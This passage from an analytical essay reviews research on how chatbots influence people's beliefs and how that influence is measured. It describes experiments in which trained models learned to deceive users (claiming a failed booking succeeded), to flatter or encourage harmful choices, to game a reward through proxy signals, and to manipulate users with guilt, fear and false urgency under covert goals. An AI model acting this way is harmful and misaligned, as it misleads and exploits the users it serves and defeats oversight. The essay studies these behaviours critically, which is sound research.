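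Optimizing for a person's present preferences can also give a system an incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his present ambition would encourage him to become a poet, and so turn him into someone who regretted becoming one.

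Carroll and colleagues classify Farquhar and colleagues' method as one that judges outcomes by the preferences a person would have developed without the system. This avoids some lock-in, because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But it gives the system no credit for helping someone reach better judgement than she would have reached alone, which is a tutor's purpose. They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective requires that every version of the person would prefer the system's conduct to inaction, and sometimes only inaction meets that condition.

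### Language models that learn from users' reactions

The methods described so far date from before 2025 and are supported by theory and small simulations. Experiments on language models have since provided better evidence that the problem is real, but they have not yet shown that these methods solve it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small version of Meta's Llama model to win approval from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a user described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage such users. In another, a ticket booking failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

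Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users in the first setting respond well to honest advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Published tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

Adding examples of safe conduct did little to prevent these behaviours, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about the ticket and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

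Not all of this involves using a belief as a means. The user who is tempted by drugs already wants encouragement, so the model can earn approval without changing her mind. A third setting comes closer, because the user was undecided about something harmful, such as whether to try smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made her more likely to do it. She then had a good experience, which raised her later ratings. The model's reply therefore affected its reward through her decision. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, and because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show that real people would have been misled.

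The model could single out susceptible users because it could tell who they were. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model can't identify them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of users who wanted this reassurance from none to half, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

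Before training, the model told about 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. That figure stayed almost the same after training without validation-seekers, and rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training group. People at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong got no measurable protection from asking. The figure rose by about 11 points for them and 13 for those who made no request.

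When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model behaved much more like Williams and colleagues' model. It reassured at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. If a model can identify susceptible users, comparing its replies to them with its replies to other users will reveal the difference. If it can't, it may treat both groups almost alike, and only a comparison with the model before training will reveal the change. Zhang and colleagues measured only the model's replies, not whether reading them led people to think themselves blameless.

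Some evidence from real users suggests that their approval is a poor training reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot in public use whose developers found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and often skip it when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question. After an experiment failed, the developers stopped training the chatbot directly on predicted approval and used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

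MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is the method that comes closest to applying instrumental control incentives to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, while MONA rewards it only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what actually happens. The paper proves that a system trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, and it treats Everitt and colleagues' frozen-opinion recommender as a special case.

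In one test, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this, but the problem returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of letting another model make the decision. As in the case of the mace, blocking one variable was not enough while the reward still depended on something that could serve as a proxy for it.

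MONA would remove a chatbot's incentive to cast doubt on a doctor today so that the user comes back next week, but not its incentive to flatter the user for an immediate thumbs-up. The paper says that MONA can't prevent a model from matching users' beliefs in a single reply. The model would also still gain by misleading the overseer about whether a reply was useful. MONA is therefore better suited to preventing the slow, indirect manipulation in the supplement example than most of the behavior the models learned from simulated users' approval.

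## What the measured effect depends on: the comparison and the time allowed

Developers who use a path-specific objective have to decide how a user's beliefs would develop by default. Researchers make much the same decision when they choose an experiment's comparison condition, and they also have to decide how long to wait before measuring beliefs. Both choices affect the size of the measured effect, and the comparison can reverse its direction.

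In the supplement example, the chatbot's doubts about the doctor raised average credence from 0.38 to 0.54, an effect of +0.16. But suppose these users would otherwise have used a search engine that sent all of them to the forum. Their average would have been 0.70, so compared with the search engine, the chatbot lowered credence by 0.16. The first figure is useful to a developer considering removing the remarks about doctors, and the second to someone choosing between the chatbot and the search engine.

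In real experiments, too, the measured effect depends on the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a static AI-written message. Those figures imply that the message moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. The conversation's effect is therefore about 10 points compared with no persuasion, but about 3 compared with the static message. For GPT-4.5, the advantage over a static message was 3.60 points, or 52%. This advantage may not be general, since Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that interacting with an AI persuades people much more than a single generic message does.

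| Comparison condition | Question it answers | What the effect includes |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | What difference does the conversation make? | Everything about it, including the time spent thinking about the topic |
| Conversation about something unrelated | What difference does discussing this topic with the chatbot make? | The chatbot's words and the user's own thinking, but not the general experience of using a chatbot |
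| Static text | What does a conversation add to a written argument? | The exchange itself, and any difference in length or content |
| Encyclopedia article | What changes if people look things up with the chatbot instead? | Differences in selection, emphasis and wording |
| Unmodified chatbot | What difference does a particular change to the chatbot make? | Only the change, and not any slant the chatbot already had |
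| Group deliberation | Does the chatbot move opinion as informed discussion does? | Any difference between the two in the pattern of opinion change |

None of these conditions is neutral. A static text can push people too, as the slanted information cards in Google DeepMind's study may have done. Researchers can add other comparisons for other purposes. A campaign deciding how to spend its budget, for example, needs a comparison with advertisements more than a comparison with no message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people, and found that the models were more persuasive.

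A second comparison can also help interpret the first. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking with an AI or human adviser, or without advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ across the three groups. If the study had included only the two advised groups, equal donations could have meant that the AI and human advisers were equally influential. The result from the group without advice makes it more likely that neither had much influence.

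### Chatbot summaries and Wikipedia

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied people who were only looking something up. They asked 1,912 Americans to read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of protests in 1968 by students who wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of colour.

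The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, they told the model to act as a historian and teacher but gave it no political instructions. They had it frame the events in a liberal way for the second and a conservative way for the third. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

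The last column below gives each effect in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, so it allows rough comparisons between studies that use different scales.

| Summary | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
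| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |

The default summaries moved opinion 0.10 points in the liberal direction compared with Wikipedia, and 0.10 points in the conservative direction compared with the liberal summaries. Shu and colleagues attribute the first difference to latent bias, a slant that a model acquires in training and that appears unprompted.

Everyone in the experiment read a summary, however, so nobody knows what people would have thought after reading nothing. If their average would have been 3.57, the default summaries had no effect and Wikipedia made people more conservative. If it would have been 3.40, both made people more liberal. The difference between the two groups of readers therefore can't show by itself which text was slanted. There is some separate evidence that the slant lies in the model, since GPT-4o also tended to give other, similar events a liberal framing,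 even when the researchers used a simpler instruction.

Wikipedia is still a sensible comparison, because someone who asks a chatbot about an old strike might well have read the Wikipedia article instead. The experiment shows how her opinion is likely to differ because she used the chatbot.

The result for the default summaries is also less certain than the one for the liberal summaries. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the liberal summaries moved all three groups, while the default summaries had no significant effect on any of them. This could be because effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate support for there being no effect in each group, and it is hard to see how the summaries could shift readers as a whole without shifting any of these groups.

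The measured effect also depends on which events the experiment uses. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the experiment probably found an effect because few people knew about these events. If the team had used the attacks of 11 September 2001, it would probably have found no effect, because many people already have firm views about them.

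### Deliberation as a standard

Without the chatbot's summary, people would probably have read Wikipedia, but that doesn't show whether they would have been better informed. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a comparison meant to separate good influence from bad.

Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens about policy proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them, question competing experts, and then answer the survey again. The change in the average answer is an estimate of how public opinion would move if people had the time and information to think the issue through.

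Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in all. Some proposals were about taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and the rest were about how AI chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated a set of proposals from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models (including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4), and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the proposals and the others discussed travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone.

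The score is based on two numbers for each proposal: the average change in opinion after the chatbot conversations and the average change in the deliberative poll. The researchers tested whether proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This was true for both the American policy questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong by chance if there were none. The researchers found no significant association among people who discussed travel.

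The case for this standard is that people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinion should move. Supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage might both agree that talking to people with different views and questioning experts is a fair way to form an opinion. Hewitt and colleagues add that participants in such polls learn more about the issue and change their minds mainly because they recognise good reasons. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation, that gives some initial reason to think its influence is good. If it moves opinion in the opposite direction, someone should investigate, especially if the change would benefit the company that made the chatbot.

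The standard is reasonable, but the score uses only part of the information. A correlation measures whether two lists rise and fall together, and ignores their size and their starting point. Suppose a deliberative poll changed average support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1. All three of these chatbots would have a perfect correlation of 1 with the poll:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
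|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Chatbot A | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Chatbot B | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Chatbot C | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Chatbot B moves people three times as far as deliberation did. Chatbot C increases support for the third proposal, which deliberation made less popular. Researchers can find such cases by looking at the changes for each proposal, and Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one by one.

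An average also doesn't show whether people came to disagree more or less. In the deliberative polls on American policy, opinions moved closer together, and the gap between the average views of Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, the gap between the parties was about the same as before. Individual opinions spread out slightly, though not significantly more than among people who discussed travel. The researchers suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but their data can't confirm this.

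The travel conversations are a weaker control than they seem, because someone chatting about travel has little reason to spend ten minutes thinking about tax reform. This weakens the conclusion Hewitt and colleagues draw from them, that the association didn't come from people thinking about the issue by themselves. A better control group would spend those ten minutes writing down their own thoughts about tax reform. The travel group was also only a third as large as the other group, so a real association would have been harder to detect there.

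Hewitt and colleagues call the benchmark procedural, and they chose deliberative polls because of how people reach their opinions there, but the score compares only where average opinion ended up. They accept that a chatbot could reach a similar result by very different means. In a later article, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say that a model might move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They therefore recommend using the benchmark alongside other tests, and don't want developers to train models to score well on it. They consider a correlation of zero or below a cause for concern, but they don't treat a correlation of 1 as the ideal. The benchmark is therefore more useful for detecting possible problems than for showing that a model's influence is good.

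### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most persuasion experiments compare people who had a persuasive conversation with people who didn't. Outside an experiment, users choose what to talk about, and many will never discuss the topic at all. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they do choose. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

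- Hidden persuasion: for eight weeks, people used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing its aim.
- No persuasion: people used the unmodified chatbot.
- Open persuasion: people used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

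The smaller figure combines how often the topic came up with how well the chatbot argued when it did. The average would be 0.034 standard deviations if one user in ten raised the topic and the hidden arguments moved those users by 0.34, but also if every user raised it and the arguments hardly worked. The difference doesn't matter for predicting this chatbot's effect on its users as a group, but it does matter if a chatbot can steer conversations towards the topic. Steering would make the chatbot much more dangerous in the first case, because hidden persuasion would be almost as powerful as open persuasion when the topic came up, but would achieve little in the second.

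Kalla's conclusion is well supported for a chatbot that discusses one policy only when users bring it up. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly a thousand people, and an effect of 0.034 would be hard to distinguish from zero. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that any effect was small than that an effect existed.

The experiment doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion weak, because the two kinds of persuasion also differed in how much time people spent on the topic. It also doesn't measure any slant the unmodified chatbot already had, since all three groups used either that chatbot or a modified version of it. If the chatbot's default answers resembled GPT-4o's history summaries, they could have shifted everyone's views without affecting the result.

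Political campaigns also struggle to get people to listen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that when one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Even if the chatbots had moved everyone who replied by 12 points, as in the large British experiments, the average effect on targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points.

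Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising, so if it worked, they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence because it compares the results with polls, not with an election without AI advertising. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

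### How long an effect lasts

In Kalla's experiment, the open conversation came after the eight weeks. If the researchers surveyed people soon afterwards, its effect had little time to fade. In other experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. At that rate, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would fall to about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, which would still be about four times as large as the effect of hidden persuasion.

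David Rand, a co-author, gave a higher figure for Britain, telling AFP that around half the effect remained there after a month, and a third in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI left people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, compared with a non-political conversation. These effects are long-lasting by the standards of political persuasion, but by Rand's figures, researchers who measured only the immediate effect would have reported two or three times as much influence as remained after a month.

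An effect can shrink because users return to their earlier beliefs or because people in the comparison group also become convinced. The second happens in the earlier case of 100 convinced users, 70 of whom would have met the same claim elsewhere within a month. The average effect falls from 0.4 straight after the conversation to 0.12 a month later, so 30% of it remains. Every user still has credence 0.7, and the effect has shrunk only because the comparison group's average credence has risen.

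Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting both groups' ratings at both times. The distinction matters for anyone who wants to undo the influence, because people who have returned to their old view need no correction. The 100 users, however, still believe the claim, and on the process account most of them do so because of the chatbot.

### Whether small effects add up

Karell suggests that the small effects of AI-written history could accumulate over many uses, though he says this needs more research. Whether they do depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose a user has one conversation a week, each conversation moves her opinion by 1 point, and 40% of that effect is left after four weeks. If the effect fades at a constant rate, about a fifth of what remains disappears each week. After eight weeks she has moved about 4.1 points. She then approaches a limit of about 4.9 points,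 where each new conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one.

But effects may not fade at a constant rate. If 40% of the previous month's effect remained each month, about 1% would be left after five months. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, about 15% of the AI's effect was left after five to ten months. That experiment used different models and different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the effect fades quickly and the rest slowly or not at all. If 15% of each weekly shift were permanent, the permanent part alone would add up to 7.8 points in a year and keep growing.

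Both calculations assume that the fiftieth conversation is as persuasive as the first. This is unlikely if the chatbot repeats itself, and more plausible if it offers new facts each time. Kalla's experiment is the most direct evidence so far, and suggests that occasional arguments about one policy have little cumulative effect over eight weeks. It doesn't show what happens to someone who asks a chatbot about the news every day for years. To find that out, researchers would need to assign people to different numbers of conversations on the same topic and follow them long after the conversations stopped.

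### Whether a comparison can describe the event

The process theorist can object that all these measures change even when the conversation stays the same. Suppose one person in the history experiment read GPT-4o's default summary and came to think better of strikes. If the researchers had compared her group with readers of the liberal summaries instead of Wikipedia, the measured effect would have been −0.10 rather than +0.10, though she would have read and thought the same things. On this view, an influence is something that happened to her, so what other people read can't alter it. Hall's principle, that whether a chain is causal depends only on the chain and the laws of nature, supports the same conclusion.

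A defender of the counterfactual account can answer that each figure describes a fixed relation, just as Leeds is a fixed distance from London and a different fixed distance from York. The researchers can choose which of these relations to measure, but their choice doesn't change any of them.

Every causal question also implies a contrast. Suppose someone asks why the user in the supplement example believes the supplement is safe. If the question is why she believes this rather than thinking it unsafe, a good answer is that she read the forum instead of asking her doctor. If the question is why she believes it rather than having no opinion, a better answer is that she couldn't sleep and started looking for remedies. The doubts the chatbot raised about the doctor help answer the first question but not the second. Stating the alternatives, as Maslen proposes for chains of causes, makes clear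 which question an investigator has answered.

This reply is convincing, but it means that "How much did the chatbot influence her?" has no single answer until someone names an alternative. The right alternative usually depends on the decision being made. A developer who might change a chatbot's instructions should compare it with the unmodified version, and a school that might replace encyclopedias with chatbots should compare the two. A regulator worried about several assistants with the same slant should not compare them only with one another, because that comparison could show no effect even if they all had a large one.

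The process account doesn't require choosing a comparison when the question is only whether a chatbot's words helped produce a belief. An investigator can trace the reader's new opinion of strikes to a sentence in the summary without knowing what the reader would otherwise have read. But the investigator could similarly trace a Wikipedia reader's opinion to the Wikipedia article. Tracing both opinions would show that both texts influenced their readers, but not which text was slanted or by how much.

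An investigator needs some idea of a normal summary to call another one slanted. GPT-4o's default summary leans liberal if Wikipedia's emphasis is taken as normal, but an investigator who started from GPT-4o's emphasis would conclude that Wikipedia leans conservative. In the example of the doctor's letter, the missing warning likewise counted as an influence only because people expect a summary to include it.

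Under the process account, an investigator can show that a chatbot's words contributed to a belief without making a comparison, but she needs one to judge slant, omissions or the size of the effect. The comparison is easier to overlook here than in an experiment, because she can call a summary one-sided without describing the balanced summary she has in mind. An experimenter has to produce the comparison text and give it to people, so others can read it and object that it is slanted too.

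## Whether manipulative conduct in a transcript predicts changed beliefs

To find out what people would otherwise have believed, researchers need a comparison group, which is expensive. Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people to test a single model for manipulation. A cheaper method is to have the chatbot hold thousands of test conversations with a language model playing the user, then search the transcripts for guilt trips and false promises. Developers can also do this before the public has used the chatbot.

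When evaluators assess the "process" of influence, they judge how a chatbot tries to influence someone by reading what it writes. The process account requires more than evidence of an attempt, because a guilt trip that the user dismisses produces no belief. An investigator tracing a belief to its source starts with something the user believes, whereas an evaluator usually examines only the chatbot's words.

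Evaluators who check a transcript only for manipulative conduct can defend this on moral grounds, by arguing that such conduct is wrong whether or not it works. They can also argue that it predicts changed beliefs, which researchers have begun to test.

### Process harm and outcome harm

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish harm from the process of persuasion from harm from its outcome. If a chatbot manipulates someone into believing that she has no friends, and she then hurts herself, her injury is an outcome harm. The manipulation itself is a process harm because it fails to respect her ability to think for herself. In their later experimental paper, Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, but that it involves outcome harm only if the attempt changes what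 the person believes or does in a way that is against her interests.

A harmful process and a harmful outcome can each occur without the other. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded, with good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal, without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The outcome is terrible even though the persuasion was honest. Conversely, a chatbot might manipulate a user into doing something good for her by inventing a deadline for booking an overdue medical check.

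The moral argument for counting failed attempts is that manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, meaning it always counts against an action, even when other considerations outweigh it. A practical argument is that a developer can observe what a model writes before release but can't know whom it will talk to, and a false deadline that one user ignores may work on another.

However, calling a failed attempt at manipulation a harm stretches the word. A woman who hangs up on a fraudster has been wronged, but she is no worse off. "Wrong" or "risk" would be more accurate. The case for monitoring attempts would be just as strong, because conduct can warrant intervention even when it causes no harm. For example, the law punishes drunk drivers who get home safely.

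A harder problem is that manipulation is defined partly by its likely effects. El-Sayed and colleagues define a manipulative output as one that is likely to convince people, does so by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. An evaluator can guess from the text whether a message is likely to have these effects, but only evidence about how people respond can show whether the guess is right.

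### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured conduct and results in the same research. They ran nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one on each of three topics in each of three countries. In the public policy experiments, participants considered a national issue, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. The health experiments used the pairs of invented supplements.

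About a third of the participants talked with a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked with a model that had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The remaining participants turned over information cards that favoured one side.

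The researchers then used a language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- making the user doubt the people and institutions around her
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. So a model with a covert goal will sometimes manipulate people without being told to.

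The researchers scored changes in belief according to each participant's first answer. If a participant already leaned towards the model's side or was exactly neutral, they counted her view as strengthened when she moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. If she leaned the other way, they counted her view as flipped when she crossed the midpoint. These thresholds make the results easy to read but lose some information, since a move from 51 to 49 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

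The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Information cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: choice strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: choice flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

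On policy questions, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. The version instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues in more than three times as many responses as the other version, but the two did not differ significantly in how many minds they changed. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative conduct doesn't consistently predict its success, and that evaluators should measure the two separately.

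The recommendation is sound, but the policy result is weaker evidence than it looks. The share of flipped views was about 3 percentage points higher with instructions to manipulate, but with roughly 500 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points lower to 10 points higher. The gap between the per-response cue rates, 30.3% and 8.8%, also overstates how much the two groups' experiences differed, because each participant read at least five responses. If cues occurred independently across responses, about 84% of five-response conversations in the first group and 37% in the second would contain at least one. Cues probably cluster, so the real figures are probably lower, but many people in the second group must have encountered some manipulation.

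The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference on three of the six measures in the table, all in the other two subjects. It strengthened more people's choices in finance, and it both strengthened and flipped more people's preferences in health. But the researchers scored cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the scoring, so the experiments compare conduct with results only for policy. Nobody knows whether the extra changes in finance and health went along with extra cues.

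The instruction also changed more than the number of cues. The model without the instruction was told not to deceive, and replies that appeal to guilt may have less room for facts, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be the most persuasive content. The cues could have persuaded users while the loss of facts cancelled their effect. A better comparison would keep the factual content of each reply the same and add or remove only the cue.

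### What the information cards can show

Participants who turned over cards also received one-sided information. In the policy experiments, all six cards argued for the same side. In finance and health, three cards praised one option and three criticised the other. The comparison therefore measures only how much more a conversation changed people's minds than slanted text did.

This affects the paper's ranking of the three subjects, in which manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. When instructed to manipulate, the model strengthened preferences more often in health (59% of the people whose preferences could be strengthened) than in finance (49%). Finance ranks first largely because the cards used for comparison strengthened only 17% of preferences there, while the health cards strengthened 58%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have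 worked so well because they looked like reviews from other users, whereas the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions.

The cards explain only part of the health results. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical subjects. On a five-point scale, they rated the knowledge of the model with only a covert goal at 2.8 in health and 4.3 in policy. That may be why it did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

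After the conversation, participants could also act on their views. In finance, 62% of those who talked with the model told to manipulate put some of a real bonus into their chosen strategy, or believed they were doing so, compared with 52% of those who saw cards. On policy, 40% agreed to sign a petition for the model's side, compared with 34%. Neither version of the model had a significant effect on donations to campaign groups, requests for professional advice or purchases of supplements. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of these actions.

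People in India also differed significantly from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, their views strengthened less often, but they were more willing to commit to an action or spend money. These comparisons pooled the conditions, so they show that people in the three countries responded differently to the task. To show that the AI had a different effect in India, the researchers would have to compare Indians who talked with the AI to Indians who saw the cards.

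### Cues and the people who receive them

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether each common cue was associated with changed beliefs. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. No cue predicted what participants did. Some of the associations may be due to chance, since the researchers tested several cues against four outcomes each.

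It would be a mistake to conclude that guilt trips don't work. A chatbot responds to the user, and it may resort to guilt when she resists. Suppose a chatbot talks with 100 receptive users and 100 resistant ones. Without a guilt trip, 80% of the receptive users and 20% of the resistant ones change their minds. A guilt trip raises both figures by 10 percentage points, but the chatbot mostly uses it on people who resist:

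| | Receptive users | Resistant users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot uses guilt | 9 of 10 change | 21 of 70 change | 30 of 80 (38%) |
| Chatbot doesn't use guilt | 72 of 90 change | 6 of 30 change | 78 of 120 (65%) |

In these transcripts, people would change their minds much less often after a guilt trip, even though the guilt trip made every user more likely to change. The positive associations could be misleading for the same reason. A model might malign an out-group mainly when the user has already complained about it, and such a user may be easy to convince.

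The researchers randomised the instructions, not the cues, so their data can't rule out either explanation. They could measure the effect of guilt by having a model write two versions of a reply when a user resists, one with a guilt trip and one without, and sending one at random.

### Recognising manipulation in a transcript

Evaluators have to identify manipulative cues correctly before they can test whether those cues predict changed beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues tested their automated judge on clear examples labelled by outside experts, and it was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of mostly borderline cases, it matched ordinary people's labels only 57.3% of the time. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the harder cases agreed with the judge slightly more than with the ordinary people.

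Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had even more trouble labelling tactics consistently. Two of the researchers separately labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. Random labelling errors tend to make a link between tactics and beliefs look weaker than it is, so a low correlation may partly reflect poor labels.

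Some disagreements can't be settled from the text alone. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates a danger or makes one up, so an evaluator who reads that a medicine can damage the liver has to know something about the medicine before she can call the warning manipulative. In the supplement example, she would have to know whether the doctor really was careless, and the transcript doesn't include the doctor's record.

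A list of cues also misses manipulation that uses none of them. The cards in the Google DeepMind experiments were one-sided without threatening or shaming anyone. Costello and colleagues' chatbot promoted conspiracy theories with true but selective facts. In a long conversation, this selectivity may be visible only across many messages, none of which looks manipulative by itself.

### Hidden aims in everyday advice

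In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing manipulation detectors predict changes in belief. They asked 1,035 people in the US and the UK to choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. Each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, and rated the statement again. For example, someone who said she felt lonely might rate the claim that AI can provide emotional support.

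The researchers assigned each person at random to one of six conditions. In two, GPT-4o had no hidden aim. In another two, it had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on AI, encouraging her to overwork or persuading her to spend more. In the last two, it had a hidden aim meant to help the user, such as encouraging her to rest or to protect her data. Within each pair, one version of the chatbot had information about the user's personality, values and circumstances and the other didn't.

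Ratings changed by 3.3 points on average. The median change was close to zero, but the standard deviation was about 22 points, so many ratings barely changed while some rose or fell a lot. The average pools all six conditions, so it doesn't estimate the effect of the hidden aims. Smith and colleagues, who built on this experiment, report that the harmful aims produced the largest shifts.

Shen and colleagues then applied four published methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion to all the conversations. If these methods tracked influence, conversations with higher scores should have produced larger changes in belief, in either direction. Nearly all the scores were almost uncorrelated with the size of the change, with correlations between about −0.05 and 0.04. The one exception was a rating of how persuasive the chatbot was overall, which had a correlation of only 0.14.

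Noise may be part of the reason. The researchers used the whole difference between each person's two ratings, including any drift that would have occurred without the conversation, which no detector could predict. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because language models did better when the researchers asked them a different question.

For this test, four models read the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, then predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, and information about the person's background made little difference to its predictions. Only GPT-4o consistently underestimated how far people would move, although the paper's abstract reports this of the models in general. Gemini and Llama predicted larger average changes than occurred.

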